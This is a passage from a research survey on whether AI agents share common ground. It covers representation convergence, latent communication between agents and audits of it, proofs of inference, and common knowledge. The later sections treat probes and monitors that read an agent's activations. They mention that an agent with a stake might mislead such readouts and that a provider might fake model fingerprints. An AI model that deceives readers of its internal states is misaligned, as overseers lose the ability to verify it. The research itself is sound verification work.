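The agents in each of these debates ran on the same model, but in practice agents often run on different ones. The joint autoencoder can in principle handle different models, since it learns which activations vary together across many discussions. Comparing two agents without such training is harder because separately trained models organise their activations differently, so the same position in the list can carry unrelated information in each.

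Researchers compare models by the relations between items, because they can't directly compare one model's vector for a sentence with another's. For example, they can check whether both models place "the train is late" near "the train is delayed" and far from "the budget is fixed". In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They reported such convergence even between language models and vision models.

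*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of this convergence came from how researchers measured it. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one model with those in the other. Its score tends to rise when models have more activations per layer, even if the representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to match by luck.

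Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that one model's vector for a picture lined up with the other's vector for the wrong caption. If $s$ is the original score and $\tau$ is a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed, the corrected score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.2. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure, mutual nearest neighbours, counts how many of the ten items closest to each item in one model are also among the ten closest in the other. Its correlation with capability stayed at about 0.85 after correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between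 them.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement extends beyond immediate neighbours. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the items, and counted the links that appeared in both trees. This overlap also tended to grow with model size. The distances between items matched much less well. When they weighted shared neighbours by how closely the models agreed on their distance, so that a 10 percent difference cut a neighbour's weight to about 0.39, the score fell to 39 percent of its original value. The growth with model size also weakened as they required closer agreement.

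Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies differ because they use different criteria for alignment. They find that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria independently trained models reliably meet.

Shared neighbours are weak evidence of common ground between agents. Two models could both place "the train is late" next to "the train is delayed" even if one treats the sentence as true and the other treats it as false. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more general objection that similar internal structures don't establish shared content without some criterion for what determines that content.

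### Are models more alike when they agree?

Usama and Chang (2026) tested this in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They gave 14 language models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, then used CKA to measure how the similarity of the models' middle-layer activations varied with their answers.

| Problems on which the two models | Average CKA |
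|---|---|
| gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| gave different answers | 0.951 |
| were both right | 0.897 |
| were both wrong | 0.959 |

Models' activations were, if anything, slightly more similar when the models disagreed. This difference may not be reliable, because raw CKA also rises when fewer problems are compared, and the number of problems in each group varied between pairs of models. But the results don't support the idea that high similarity indicates agreement.

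A high similarity score between models' activations may indicate little more than a similar design. In Usama and Chang's comparison, untrained models, whose parameters were still random, had an average score of 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. The untrained models had learned nothing, so their similarity can't have come from shared knowledge.

The result also depends on which layers are compared. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether its answer would be right. The models' average similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Models seem to process a question in similar ways and then diverge as they prepare an answer. A comparison of early layers could therefore show a close match between A and B because both had read the question about the airport, before either had settled on a vehicle.

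Probes also transferred poorly between models. Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly. On other models, the probe was right 66 percent of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 percent of the time.

### Translating one model's vectors into another's

If two models arrange texts in similar ways, it may be possible to convert vectors from one to the other. A researcher could then look for A's representation of a claim among B's activations. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built such a translator for embedding models. Their method, vec2vec, doesn't need to see the same text in both models. It learns to map each model's vectors into a common space and out again, under several constraints:

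- A second network, trained to spot translated vectors, should be unable to tell them from the target model's own.
- A vector translated there and back should end up close to where it started.
- Translation should preserve the similarities between texts.

A translated vector counted as a match if it was closer to the target model's vector for the same text than to that model's vectors for 8,191 other texts. On text like the training data, 82 to 100 percent of translated vectors matched, depending on the pair of models. On medical records, the range was 1 to 100 percent. For one pair, Granite and GTE, the rate fell from 95 percent on text like the training data to 8 percent on medical records.

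Agents planning a trip or a budget could produce text unlike the translator's training data, so a researcher would have to test the translation on such discussions. Embedding models are an easier case than agents because they are designed to turn a text into a vector that captures its meaning, while an agent's activations also reflect its instructions, its plans and the word it is about to write. Even a perfect translation of A's vector for "the car is faster" would only show the researcher where to look for that claim in B. To decide whether B believes it, the researcher would still need the tests of accuracy, coherence and use that apply to any readout.

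### Would a second analysis find the same features?

The factors themselves may also depend on the analysis. A sparse autoencoder is a widely used tool that describes each vector of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept the model uses. (Its sparsity limits how many features are active at once, whereas ThoughtComm limits how many activations depend on each factor.)

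Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features appeared in both runs. They conclude that such a dictionary is a useful way to break down activations, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

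Suppose a researcher trains one dictionary on agent A's activations and another on agent B's, and finds a speed feature only in A's. B may not represent speed, or B's dictionary may have divided the same information differently. The researcher could check by training a second dictionary on A's activations. If that dictionary also lacks a speed feature, the feature's absence from B's dictionary is only weak evidence that B doesn't represent speed.

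Crosscoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, train a single dictionary on both models, so there are no separate dictionaries to match. Each feature has one output vector for each model, and researchers treat it as shared if both vectors are large enough. This makes features easier to compare, but as with ThoughtComm, shared features are just those that contribute to both models' activations, so both vectors for "speed" could be large even if A favours the car and B the train.

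If the theorems' conditions hold, two training runs on the same discussions should recover the same shared block, apart from the order of the factors and any mixing within the block. Researchers could test this prediction on real agents by training ThoughtComm's autoencoder twice from different random starts and checking whether the shared factors from one run can be calculated from the other run's shared factors alone. Zheng and colleagues did not report this test. If the two runs identified different content as shared by A and B, neither agent would have good reason to rely on either result.

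## Do agents that receive each other's internal states use them?

ThoughtComm analyses agents' activations and passes on selected factors. Other systems give one agent's internal states to another almost unprocessed. Both are forms of latent communication, in which agents send each other activations or other internal states instead of text. If the receiver uses what the sender represents, the two share at least some information. But developers usually report only how many more problems the agents solve, and that number can rise even if the receiver doesn't use what the sender represents.

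### Caches, hidden states and learned projections

*Beyond tokens* (2026) sorts these systems by what the sender passes on, which layers it connects, and how the message enters the receiver. Many of them send a key-value cache. As a model reads, each layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. At later tokens, the layer uses the keys to set how much weight each value gets. The cache stores both to avoid recomputing them. An agent that receives another agent's cache can therefore use information from a text it hasn't read itself.

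Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, use caches in a system called LatentMAS. Copies of one model play a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, and only the solver writes anything. The planner reads the problem, takes its last-layer vector $h$, and feeds it back in as its next input, after converting it to the form of an input vector:

$$e = h\,W_a, \qquad W_a \approx W_U^{+}\,W_{\mathrm{in}}.$$

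Here $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ contains the vectors that represent tokens at the input, $W_U$ is the matrix that scores tokens at the output, and $W_U^{+}$ is its pseudo-inverse, which roughly undoes it. The planner repeats this step, typically 40 to 80 times. The system then places the planner's whole cache in front of the critic's own at every layer, and does the same at each later handoff between agents.

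LatentMAS was on average 14.6 percent more accurate than a single model and 2.8 percent more accurate than the same four agents exchanging text, and it ran about four times as fast as they did. Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless because they prove that an agent produces the same output from the cache as it would from receiving the previous agent's output directly. The proof guarantees that the content reaches the receiver, but the receiver may not use it.

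Interlat, which Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, sends hidden states instead of a cache. The sender writes a plan, but the receiver gets only the last-layer vectors from which the sender chose each word. A small trained network, the adapter, rescales these vectors and puts them where words would normally go. Training rewards the receiver for acting correctly and also for responding differently to the right message $H$ than to a message $\tilde H$ from another task. This second part minimises

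$$-\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p(\cdot \mid H),\; p(\cdot \mid \tilde H)\big),$$

averaged over the words of the response. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, measures how far apart two sets of predictions are and is zero if they are identical. Since a receiver could satisfy this term with differences that don't help, another term keeps its predictions close to those it would make from the written plan. On simulated household tasks of the kind it had trained on, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 70.5 percent of the time with Interlat, 64.3 percent with the plan as text, and 62.1 percent with no message.

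Neither method can pass an unprocessed cache between models with different designs. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, train a network to translate. In their system, C2C, both models read the same question. If $C_n$ is the receiver's cache at layer $n$ and $C^S_{G(n)}$ is the sender's cache at the corresponding layer, the receiver continues from

$$C_n + F_n\big(C_n,\; C^S_{G(n)}\big).$$

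The trained network $F_n$ combines the two caches, and a gate at each layer determines whether to add the result. Both language models remain unchanged. With Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and three different senders, accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks was 9.6 to 11.9 points higher than with the receiver alone, and 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than when the models exchanged text.

### What else could produce the gain?

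A message can help the receiver just by giving it more to compute with, and training a channel also trains the receiver's side of it. Fu and colleagues ran a comparison that helps to separate these effects. Averaged over the four benchmarks, Qwen3-0.6B scored 37.0 percent alone and 41.5 percent after ordinary fine-tuning without a second model. With C2C, it scored 46.4 percent when the sender was a copy of itself and 48.0 percent when the sender was Qwen2.5-0.5B. So only about 1.6 of the 11 points gained depended on having a different model as the sender. Fu and colleagues reasonably take those points as a sign that the second model contributes something of its own.

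Any change to an agent's input can change its answer. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) reports that giving agents a text message about a different question changed between 4 and 30 percent of their answers. A mismatched-message control accounts for this by replacing the sender's message with one from another example, which has the same form but the wrong content. If the receiver does equally well with the replacement, its score is no evidence that the content mattered.

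Du and colleagues included such a control, and another that replaced the message with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance as real ones. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Message | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From the current task | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| From a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| Random, same mean and covariance | 65.7% | 64.9% |
| None | 62.1% | 62.2% |

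On seen tasks, the right message clearly helped more than a wrong one. On unseen tasks, random vectors did almost as well as the real message, but only with Qwen2.5-7B. Real messages beat random vectors on unseen tasks by 6 points with Llama 3.1 8B and by 23 points with Qwen2.5-0.5B, so there is stronger evidence that those receivers used the content.

### Splitting a gain into parts

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) turns the control into a more general audit and applies it to LatentMAS. The audit compares four settings: the receiver gets the current example's message, another example's message, a message it generates itself with the same amount of computation, or no message. $\bar D$ is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the receiver's predictions in two settings, and $\bar U$ is the receiver's average score in one setting.

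| Measure | Definition | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | $I(M;X)$, the information that message $M$ contains about $X$ | Whether the message encodes a fact about the sender, such as whether its answer is right |
| Positive listening | $\bar D_{\text{current, none}}$ | Whether having a message changes the receiver's predictions |
| Causal influence | $\bar D_{\text{current, other}}$ | Whether it matters which example the message came from |
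| Content-attributable gain | $\bar U_{\text{current}} - \bar U_{\text{other}}$ | Whether the right content improves the score |
| Self-substitution gap | $\bar U_{\text{current}} - \bar U_{\text{self}}$ | Whether a separate agent adds anything |

A probe can establish positive signalling, but the other measures concern the receiver. *LatentLens* (2026) similarly notes that a hidden state may encode information relevant to the task without being a useful input for the agent that receives it.

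The overall effect of a message on the score splits exactly into two parts:

$$\bar U_{\text{current}} - \bar U_{\text{none}} = \big(\bar U_{\text{other}} - \bar U_{\text{none}}\big) + \big(\bar U_{\text{current}} - \bar U_{\text{other}}\big).$$

For Qwen3-4B on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the result in percentage points was

$$-1.00 = -6.17 + 5.17.$$

Suppose the receiver would solve 80 percent of the problems with no message. A message meant for a different problem would lower this to 73.83 percent, and the right message would raise it to 79 percent. Receiving a message therefore hurt, but the right content made up for most of the damage. Comparing only the first and last figures would hide both effects. The receiver did 2 points better with a message it generated for itself than with the sender's, though the difference could be chance, so there was no sign that it needed another agent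 to supply this content.

A large gain can also be misleading. LatentMAS raised Qwen3-8B's score on the harder MATH-500 problems by 10 points, but about 8 of those points remained when the message came from a different problem. This audit was small, with 60 to 100 GSM8K problems and 40 to 60 MATH-500 problems per model. On GSM8K, both parts of the effect changed sign for Qwen3-8B, to +3.96 and −2.29, which may be due to the small sample as much as to the model.

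### Facts that only the sender has

GSM8K is an awkward test of communication, since the receiver can read the problem and often solve it alone. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, also tested LatentMAS on a task that the receiver can't solve without the sender. The sender reads four made-up facts, such as that "invyqqz" keeps the signal word "zevrlel". The receiver sees only a question that gives one signal word and asks which of four names keeps it. Each example uses new random strings, so no model can know the answer from training.

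With the matching cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had instead read facts of the same form that couldn't answer the question, accuracy was 23 to 25 percent, about chance. The matching cache also gave clearly higher accuracy in four other models, from three families in all, although Mistral-Nemo-12B reached only 84 to 86 percent with it. So an agent can use facts it receives through another agent's cache.

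Cheng and colleagues then ran the same comparison on standard benchmarks. Qwen3-8B's results on the made-up facts differed clearly from its results on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Cache the receiver gets | Made-up facts | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| From the current example | 100% | 75.2% |
| From another example | 11–12% | 74.8% |
| All zeros | 2% | 60.5% |

On MedQA, zeroing the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with a cache from another patient's case lowered it by only 0.4. This suggests that the 14.7-point drop doesn't measure the value of the sender's thoughts.

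A further test, in which the receiver got no cache, helps explain the 14.7-point loss. Accuracy was 64.2 percent, so about 3.7 points of the loss came from the zeros themselves, which are an unnatural input. Another 10.6 points reflected the benefit of having any real cache. Part of that benefit was help with the format of answers rather than with medicine. Without a cache, 554 of 2,500 responses had no answer in the required form, compared with 34 with the matching cache.

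The other benchmarks gave similar results. Cheng and colleagues used an equivalence test, which can show that a difference is smaller than a chosen size. They based their threshold of 2.8 points on the advantage over text agents that Zou and colleagues report. In all seven combinations of a Qwen3 model and a benchmark, the difference between a matching and a mismatched cache was within 2.8 points. The only detectable advantage from matching was 1.5 points, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. Zhang and Emu had found 5.17 points for the same model and benchmark, but Cheng and colleagues used five times as many problems and more runs, so their figure is probably more reliable. For Mistral-Nemo-12B they found no advantage from matching, but the results were too variable to establish equivalence.

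In these tests, replacing the cache with random numbers of the same scale reduced accuracy to almost nothing, so the receivers were not simply ignoring it. The most likely explanation is that they could already work out the information the sender provided. The cache also sometimes lowered accuracy. On ARC-Challenge science questions, Qwen3-4B scored 95.6 percent with no cache and 88.3 percent with the matching one.

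### Other channels, same test

A receiver may not get the sender's facts through the channel even when it needs them. Cheng and colleagues repeated the made-up-facts test with C2C, sending from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B. The receiver answered about 23 percent of questions correctly with the matching cache. Compared with a mismatched cache, the differences were +2.0, +0.6 and −1.8 points in the three runs, so they detected no transfer of content specific to the example. The receiver could do the task when they put the facts in its text, answering at least 498 of 500 questions correctly.

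C2C's reported gains may still be real. Fu and colleagues mostly tested much smaller receivers, and they trained their network on cases where both models read the same text, which is a different task from passing on facts that only the sender has read. Cheng and colleagues also considered whether random strings were too unlike C2C's training data, but they got the same result when they embedded the facts in ordinary paragraphs.

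Cheng and colleagues found partial transfer with *KVComm* (2025), a system that reduces communication by sending the cache from only selected layers. Using 11 of the 36 layers, the receiver got 31 to 33 percent right with the matching cache and 22 to 23 percent with a mismatched one. This difference is about a tenth of the effect that the full cache had in LatentMAS, even though they chose the layers using examples of the same task, which should have favoured KVComm.

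### Using a message and being misled by it

Qwen3-8B used the content of the cache it received even when the cache came from a different example. It then did worse than chance on the made-up facts, and about 64 percent of its answers were the correct answer to the other example, compared with 21 to 23 percent when the sender had read irrelevant facts.

An observer might not notice that the receiver has been given the wrong cache. In the version with ordinary paragraphs, about 98 percent of responses based on another example's cache were in the required form, but only 5 or 6 percent were correct. Like Bob when he mishears Ann, the misled receiver has no reason to ask again. When the cache was all zeros or came from irrelevant facts, about three quarters or more of the responses had no usable answer, which at least shows that something has failed. When Cheng and colleagues also gave the receiver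 the right facts as text, it answered every question correctly despite the wrong cache. Repeating an important fact in words could therefore protect against this kind of error, although the receiver no longer needed the cache once it had the facts as text.

A message from the right example can also mislead the receiver if the sender is mistaken. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-4B answer questions separately and then revise their answers after receiving a message from another copy. On MedQA, when the receiver had been wrong and the sender right, the receiver corrected its answer 70 percent of the time after receiving a cache adapted from LatentMAS, compared with 7 percent when it revised without a message. When the receiver had been right and the sender wrong, the receiver kept its correct answer 33 percent of the time with the cache, compared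 with 98 percent without a message. Full text messages had a similar effect, with receivers correcting their answer 80 percent of the time in the first case and keeping it 42 percent of the time in the second.

The gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Li and colleagues estimate accuracy on all the MedQA questions at 69.9 percent with the cache and 70.3 percent without a message. This makes the results on ordinary benchmarks harder to interpret, because Cheng and colleagues measured only how matching affected accuracy. A receiver could use the sender's content often and still gain nothing on average if the content misled it as often as it helped. Comparing individual answers as well as scores would show how often this happened.

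How the receiver treats a message also depends on its instructions. Li and colleagues told the receiver to check each outside claim against the problem before checking its own reasoning. With the LatentMAS cache, it then corrected fewer of its mistakes on MedQA (44 percent) but kept more of its right answers (78 percent), which was a better balance. The same instruction made the balance worse for a different latent channel.

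### Agents that exchange half-formed answers

The two audits covered models that write from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts with a masked answer and revises all of it repeatedly. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, let two such agents exchange four short vectors while they are still revising. In one test, based on science questions from a collection called QASC, each agent saw one of the two facts that support the answer. The receiving agent scored 72.6 percent with no message, 80.8 percent with the right messages and 46.8 percent with messages from another question. Zhang and Emu's formula gives

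$$+8.2 = -25.8 + 34.0.$$

The 34-point difference is good evidence that the receiver used the content of the messages, but the right messages helped by less than that, because the wrong ones made the receiver do worse than it would have with no message. Anyone who uses the mismatched-message control also needs the score without a message.

Gazzaev and colleagues also changed single facts, which gives more precise evidence. One agent knew which of ten slots to look up, and the other had the table of codes for the slots. When the researchers replaced a code in the table, the first agent always gave the new code, even though its own text had not changed. But the adapter used here was trained for that particular task, and early attempts to reuse adapters on other tasks gave no detectable benefit.

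The best time to send a message depended on whether one agent had to wait for the other. In the slot task, the agents needed one message to identify the slot and another to return the code, and accuracy fell from 100 to 10.8 percent when they could exchange messages only once, at the end. On the science questions, accuracy was higher with a single late exchange (87.8 percent) than with four rounds (80.8 percent). Each agent could interpret its own fact first, and Gazzaev and colleagues suggest that repeatedly receiving provisional states interfered.

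### From a used message to common ground

Neither audit tested ThoughtComm, although Zhang and Emu mention it as a related system. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments with ThoughtComm, all the agents received the same mathematics problem and could read each other's messages, so they may rarely have needed content from the prefix. The results for LatentMAS suggest that a prefix from another problem could work about as well under those conditions. But ThoughtComm builds its prefix with a trained adapter, so it might behave differently.

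Giving agents a mismatched prefix would test whether they use ThoughtComm's content at all. ThoughtComm's more distinctive claim is that agents benefit from knowing which factors they share. To test that separately, researchers could keep the recovered factors the same but swap the weights that mark them as shared or private. If the agents behaved no differently, there would be little reason to think they were treating anything as common ground.

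A receiver can use a message without the sender learning that it did. In LatentMAS, the planner passes its cache to the critic and gets nothing back, so it can't tell whether the critic used the plan, ignored it or received a different one. In Clark and Schaefer's terms, there is a presentation but no acceptance. The planner would need a reply showing how the critic understood the plan before it could rely on the critic having it.

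## What would let one agent verify another's internal state?

A reply can show the planner how the critic understood the plan, but not whether the critic also represents something that conflicts with it. Suppose two agents, A and B, are about to debate where to hold a conference, and A receives a report that B's activations encode a fixed budget. Before relying on the report, A needs four things:

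1. Access: someone other than B can read B's activations.
2. Provenance: the activations come from the model B is supposed to run on, while it processes this conversation.
3. Validity: the reading stays accurate even if B would gain from misleading A.
4. Publicity: both agents know the result, and each knows that the other knows it.

Access to another agent's internal state is mostly a matter of permission. Cryptographers have made it feasible to verify the state's provenance, and a system that delivers every message can come close enough to making the state public between the agents. Validity is the furthest from being solved.

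### Who can read the activations?

Companies that sell access to closed models return text but keep the activations private. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving what a commercial model computed, lists activations among the things a provider needs to protect, along with weights, hidden prompts and hidden reasoning.

The simplest method is self-report, in which B's provider takes the reading and sends A the result. The provider gives away no secrets, but A has to trust the party it wants to check. A signature doesn't help, because it shows who wrote the report, not whether it is true.

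With mutual access, each agent reads the other's activations. This is already possible if both agents run on open-weight models. Activations depend only on the weights and the text, so anyone who has agent B's weights and full context can recompute them, apart from small rounding differences. But that context includes B's private instructions, which may state the highest price its client would pay.

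Two agents have the fullest access to each other when each can read the other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, for games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect", they cooperate, and neither gains by submitting something else. Neither program needs a probe, because the other program's code determines what it will do. Two copies of a language model have identical weights, but they can behave differently if their contexts differ, and nobody can work out what a model will do just by reading its billions of weights.

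In the third arrangement, a trusted reader sees both agents' activations and publishes only its verdicts on premises that both sides have agreed to check. A company that runs both agents can do this now. Agents from rival companies would need an auditor that both companies allow into their systems and trust to read accurately and keep their secrets.

### Do the activations come from B?

Even an honest reading of an agent's activations might come from the wrong model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the original weights. A provider can save money by using a smaller model, storing numbers less precisely or cutting the context short. Any of these changes the activations, so a probe tested on the original model may not work on the substitute. *AViD Workshop 2026* raises the same problem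 for safety evaluations, whose results may no longer hold if the developer has modified the model.

One way to check is to run the model again. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a compact hash of its intermediate activations, which a verifier with the same model can compare with its own. In *DiFR* (2025), the two sides share the random seed for choosing tokens, which leaves the provider almost no freedom in what it writes, and the verifier replays a sample of the outputs. Song points out that methods like these need the weights, the plain text of the context and the seed, which customers of a closed model don't have.

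Matching fingerprints may also fail to show which model wrote the text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that a provider could produce any text, compute its fingerprints afterwards and pass the test. In the debate, a cheap model could write B's messages while the advertised model only reads them. The activations would be real, but they would come from a model that plays no part in B's decisions.

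Hardware attestation avoids replay. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying it. The statement could cover the model, its context and the probe together. A would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The possible points of failure Song lists are the manufacturer's keys, its firmware, and leaks through side channels such as timing. The method also needs particular chips, and Song says it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

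### What can a cryptographic proof show?

A proof of inference doesn't depend on trusting the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of model weights. It then runs the model and produces a proof that those weights generated a given reply from a given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such a system, FlashProve, as a way to detect when a routing service or an attacker has secretly substituted a different model.

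Estimates of proving time vary with what people count. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2, presumably assuming that each new token needs its own proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token across published systems. The table compares two systems from November 2026, using figures from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026).

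| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token) | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Speed on one GPU | about 110 tokens per second | about 44 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor thread or core | about 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
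| Hides the weights | yes | no |

The cost ratios use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. At that price, a company could afford to prove the few messages that determine a debate's outcome, but probably not everything a busy agent writes.

These systems prove a computation in whole numbers, while models normally run on rounded decimals whose last digits can change with the hardware and batch size. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same top choice for the next token as the ordinary version at 86.3 percent of positions. Unless a provider serves the whole-number version, the proof applies to a model similar to the one that answered, but not the same. Either way, researchers would need to retest their probes on the whole-number version.

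Song proposes checking random samples of the ordinary computation instead, but at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in each category and still pass. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also relies on sampling, which is faster than a full proof but gives a weaker guarantee. Committing to every activation in a run took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system took 388 seconds to produce a full proof for Llama-2-7B.

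A proof about a reply is not yet a proof about a reading. The missing step looks manageable. In *NanoZK* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of the hidden state at each layer,

$$c_\ell = \mathcal{H}(h_\ell),$$

and proves each layer separately. The provider could add a proof that a particular probe, applied to the state behind $c_\ell$, gives the published result. A simple probe or a lens consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which these systems already handle. A could then learn whether B's activations passed the test without seeing the activations.

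### What if B has a reason to mislead?

Such a proof would show that someone applied the probe correctly, but not that the probe measures what B takes to be true. Training can make readouts unreliable, whether or not a developer intends it, and a cryptographic proof would still certify a misleading reading. Most tests of readouts also use models with no stake in the result, so the reported error rates may understate the errors that occur when two agents bargain over a contract.

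### Two generals and one messenger

Suppose the reading is accurate and a monitor sends it to A and B in separate messages, either of which might get lost. If A receives its copy, A doesn't know whether B has received one. B can send a confirmation, but then B doesn't know whether the confirmation has arrived.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analyse a military version of this, the coordinated attack problem. Two generals are camped on opposite hills with the enemy between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy might capture. General A sends "Let's attack at dawn", and the messenger gets through. A can't tell that he did, so A waits for an acknowledgement. B sends one, but knows that A won't attack without it, so B waits to hear that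 it has arrived. Each delivery adds one level to what the generals know about each other, but no number of deliveries is enough for them to agree to attack.

Halpern and Moses prove that no exchange of messages can guarantee a joint attack. If the messenger never gets through, B doesn't hear of the plan, so zero deliveries are too few. Suppose that $k$ deliveries are too few but $k+1$ are enough. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrives. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if the message gets lost. So $k$ deliveries are enough, which contradicts the assumption.

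When any message might fail to arrive, communication can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become common knowledge without it. This is true even if every message happens to arrive.

Reliable delivery doesn't guarantee common knowledge. Suppose every message arrives either immediately or after $\varepsilon$ seconds, and doesn't state when it was sent. After sending a message, A has to wait $\varepsilon$ seconds to be sure that B has it. B doesn't know when A sent it, so B has to wait $\varepsilon$ seconds after receiving it to be sure that A knows B has it. Each further level of A knowing that B knows takes another $\varepsilon$ seconds, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels. If A and B share a clock and the message states the time $t$ at which A sent it, its content becomes common knowledge at $t + \varepsilon$. Real clocks and networks are never perfectly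 synchronised, so Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, nobody can gain new common knowledge in practice.

### What does a public report change?

Common knowledge is much easier to reach when the parties share a memory. Halpern and Moses consider processors whose knowledge comes entirely from one common store. Anything one processor knows is then common knowledge among all of them. A thread that both agents read in full before each turn comes close to this, although each agent also has private instructions.

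The agents can read the report at different times and still have common knowledge of it. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) redefines common knowledge in terms of events instead of moments. Here, the events are the starts of A's and B's next turns. The report is common knowledge if each agent, when its turn starts, knows the content, knows that the other will know it or already knew it when the other's turn starts, and so on without end. This requires that either both turns start at some point or neither ever does. A note sent by carrier pigeon can meet the condition even if the flight takes seven or eight hours, provided that pigeons always arrive.

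Software can provide the same guarantee more easily than an army can. The system that runs the debate puts the report in both agents' contexts, states in the report that it has done so, and lets neither agent continue until both have it. Both agents also have to know that the system follows this rule. An agent may not use a report that is in its context, so each should still reply in a way that shows how it understood the result.

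When delivery can fail, a high probability of success is often enough. Suppose the enemy captures one messenger in ten. If A sends three with the same message and then attacks without waiting for an acknowledgement, B hears of the plan with probability $1 - 0.1^3 = 0.999$. Halpern and Moses also define weaker forms of common knowledge for parties that only need to act within a fixed time of each other, or eventually.

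Debates need even less. For A to argue "since the budget is fixed", A has to know that B accepts this, and B has to expect A to rely on it. If either is mistaken, B can object, and they need another message or two to clear it up. The agents are closer to the generals' position if each must pay a non-refundable deposit at the same time, and the money is lost if only one pays.

### A check before a debate

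Suppose A favours a university hall and B favours a hotel. Their operator wants them to settle what they agree on before they argue, and can read both models. The check could run as follows:

1. **List the premises.** The operator writes each one as a specific claim, such as "the client will pay no more than £40,000", since "the budget is fixed" could mean several things. The agents can reword claims or add their own. Each premise gets a rival ("the client would pay £50,000") and an unrelated control.
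2. **Ask publicly.** Both agents submit their answers at the same time, so that neither can follow the other. Each also states a consequence, such as the most they could spend on a room.
3. **Ask privately.** The operator makes a copy of each agent as it was before step 2 and asks the copy, in two different wordings. The copy has no public answer to stay consistent with.
4. **Read the activations.** Another copy compares the prices of two venues. The reader tests whether the premise scores higher than its rival and the control while the agent is doing something that depends on it.
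5. **Publish the result.** The system adds one report to both contexts, with a verdict on each premise and the known error rates.
6. **Repair mismatches.** The agents discuss every premise that did not pass, and restate the ones they settle.

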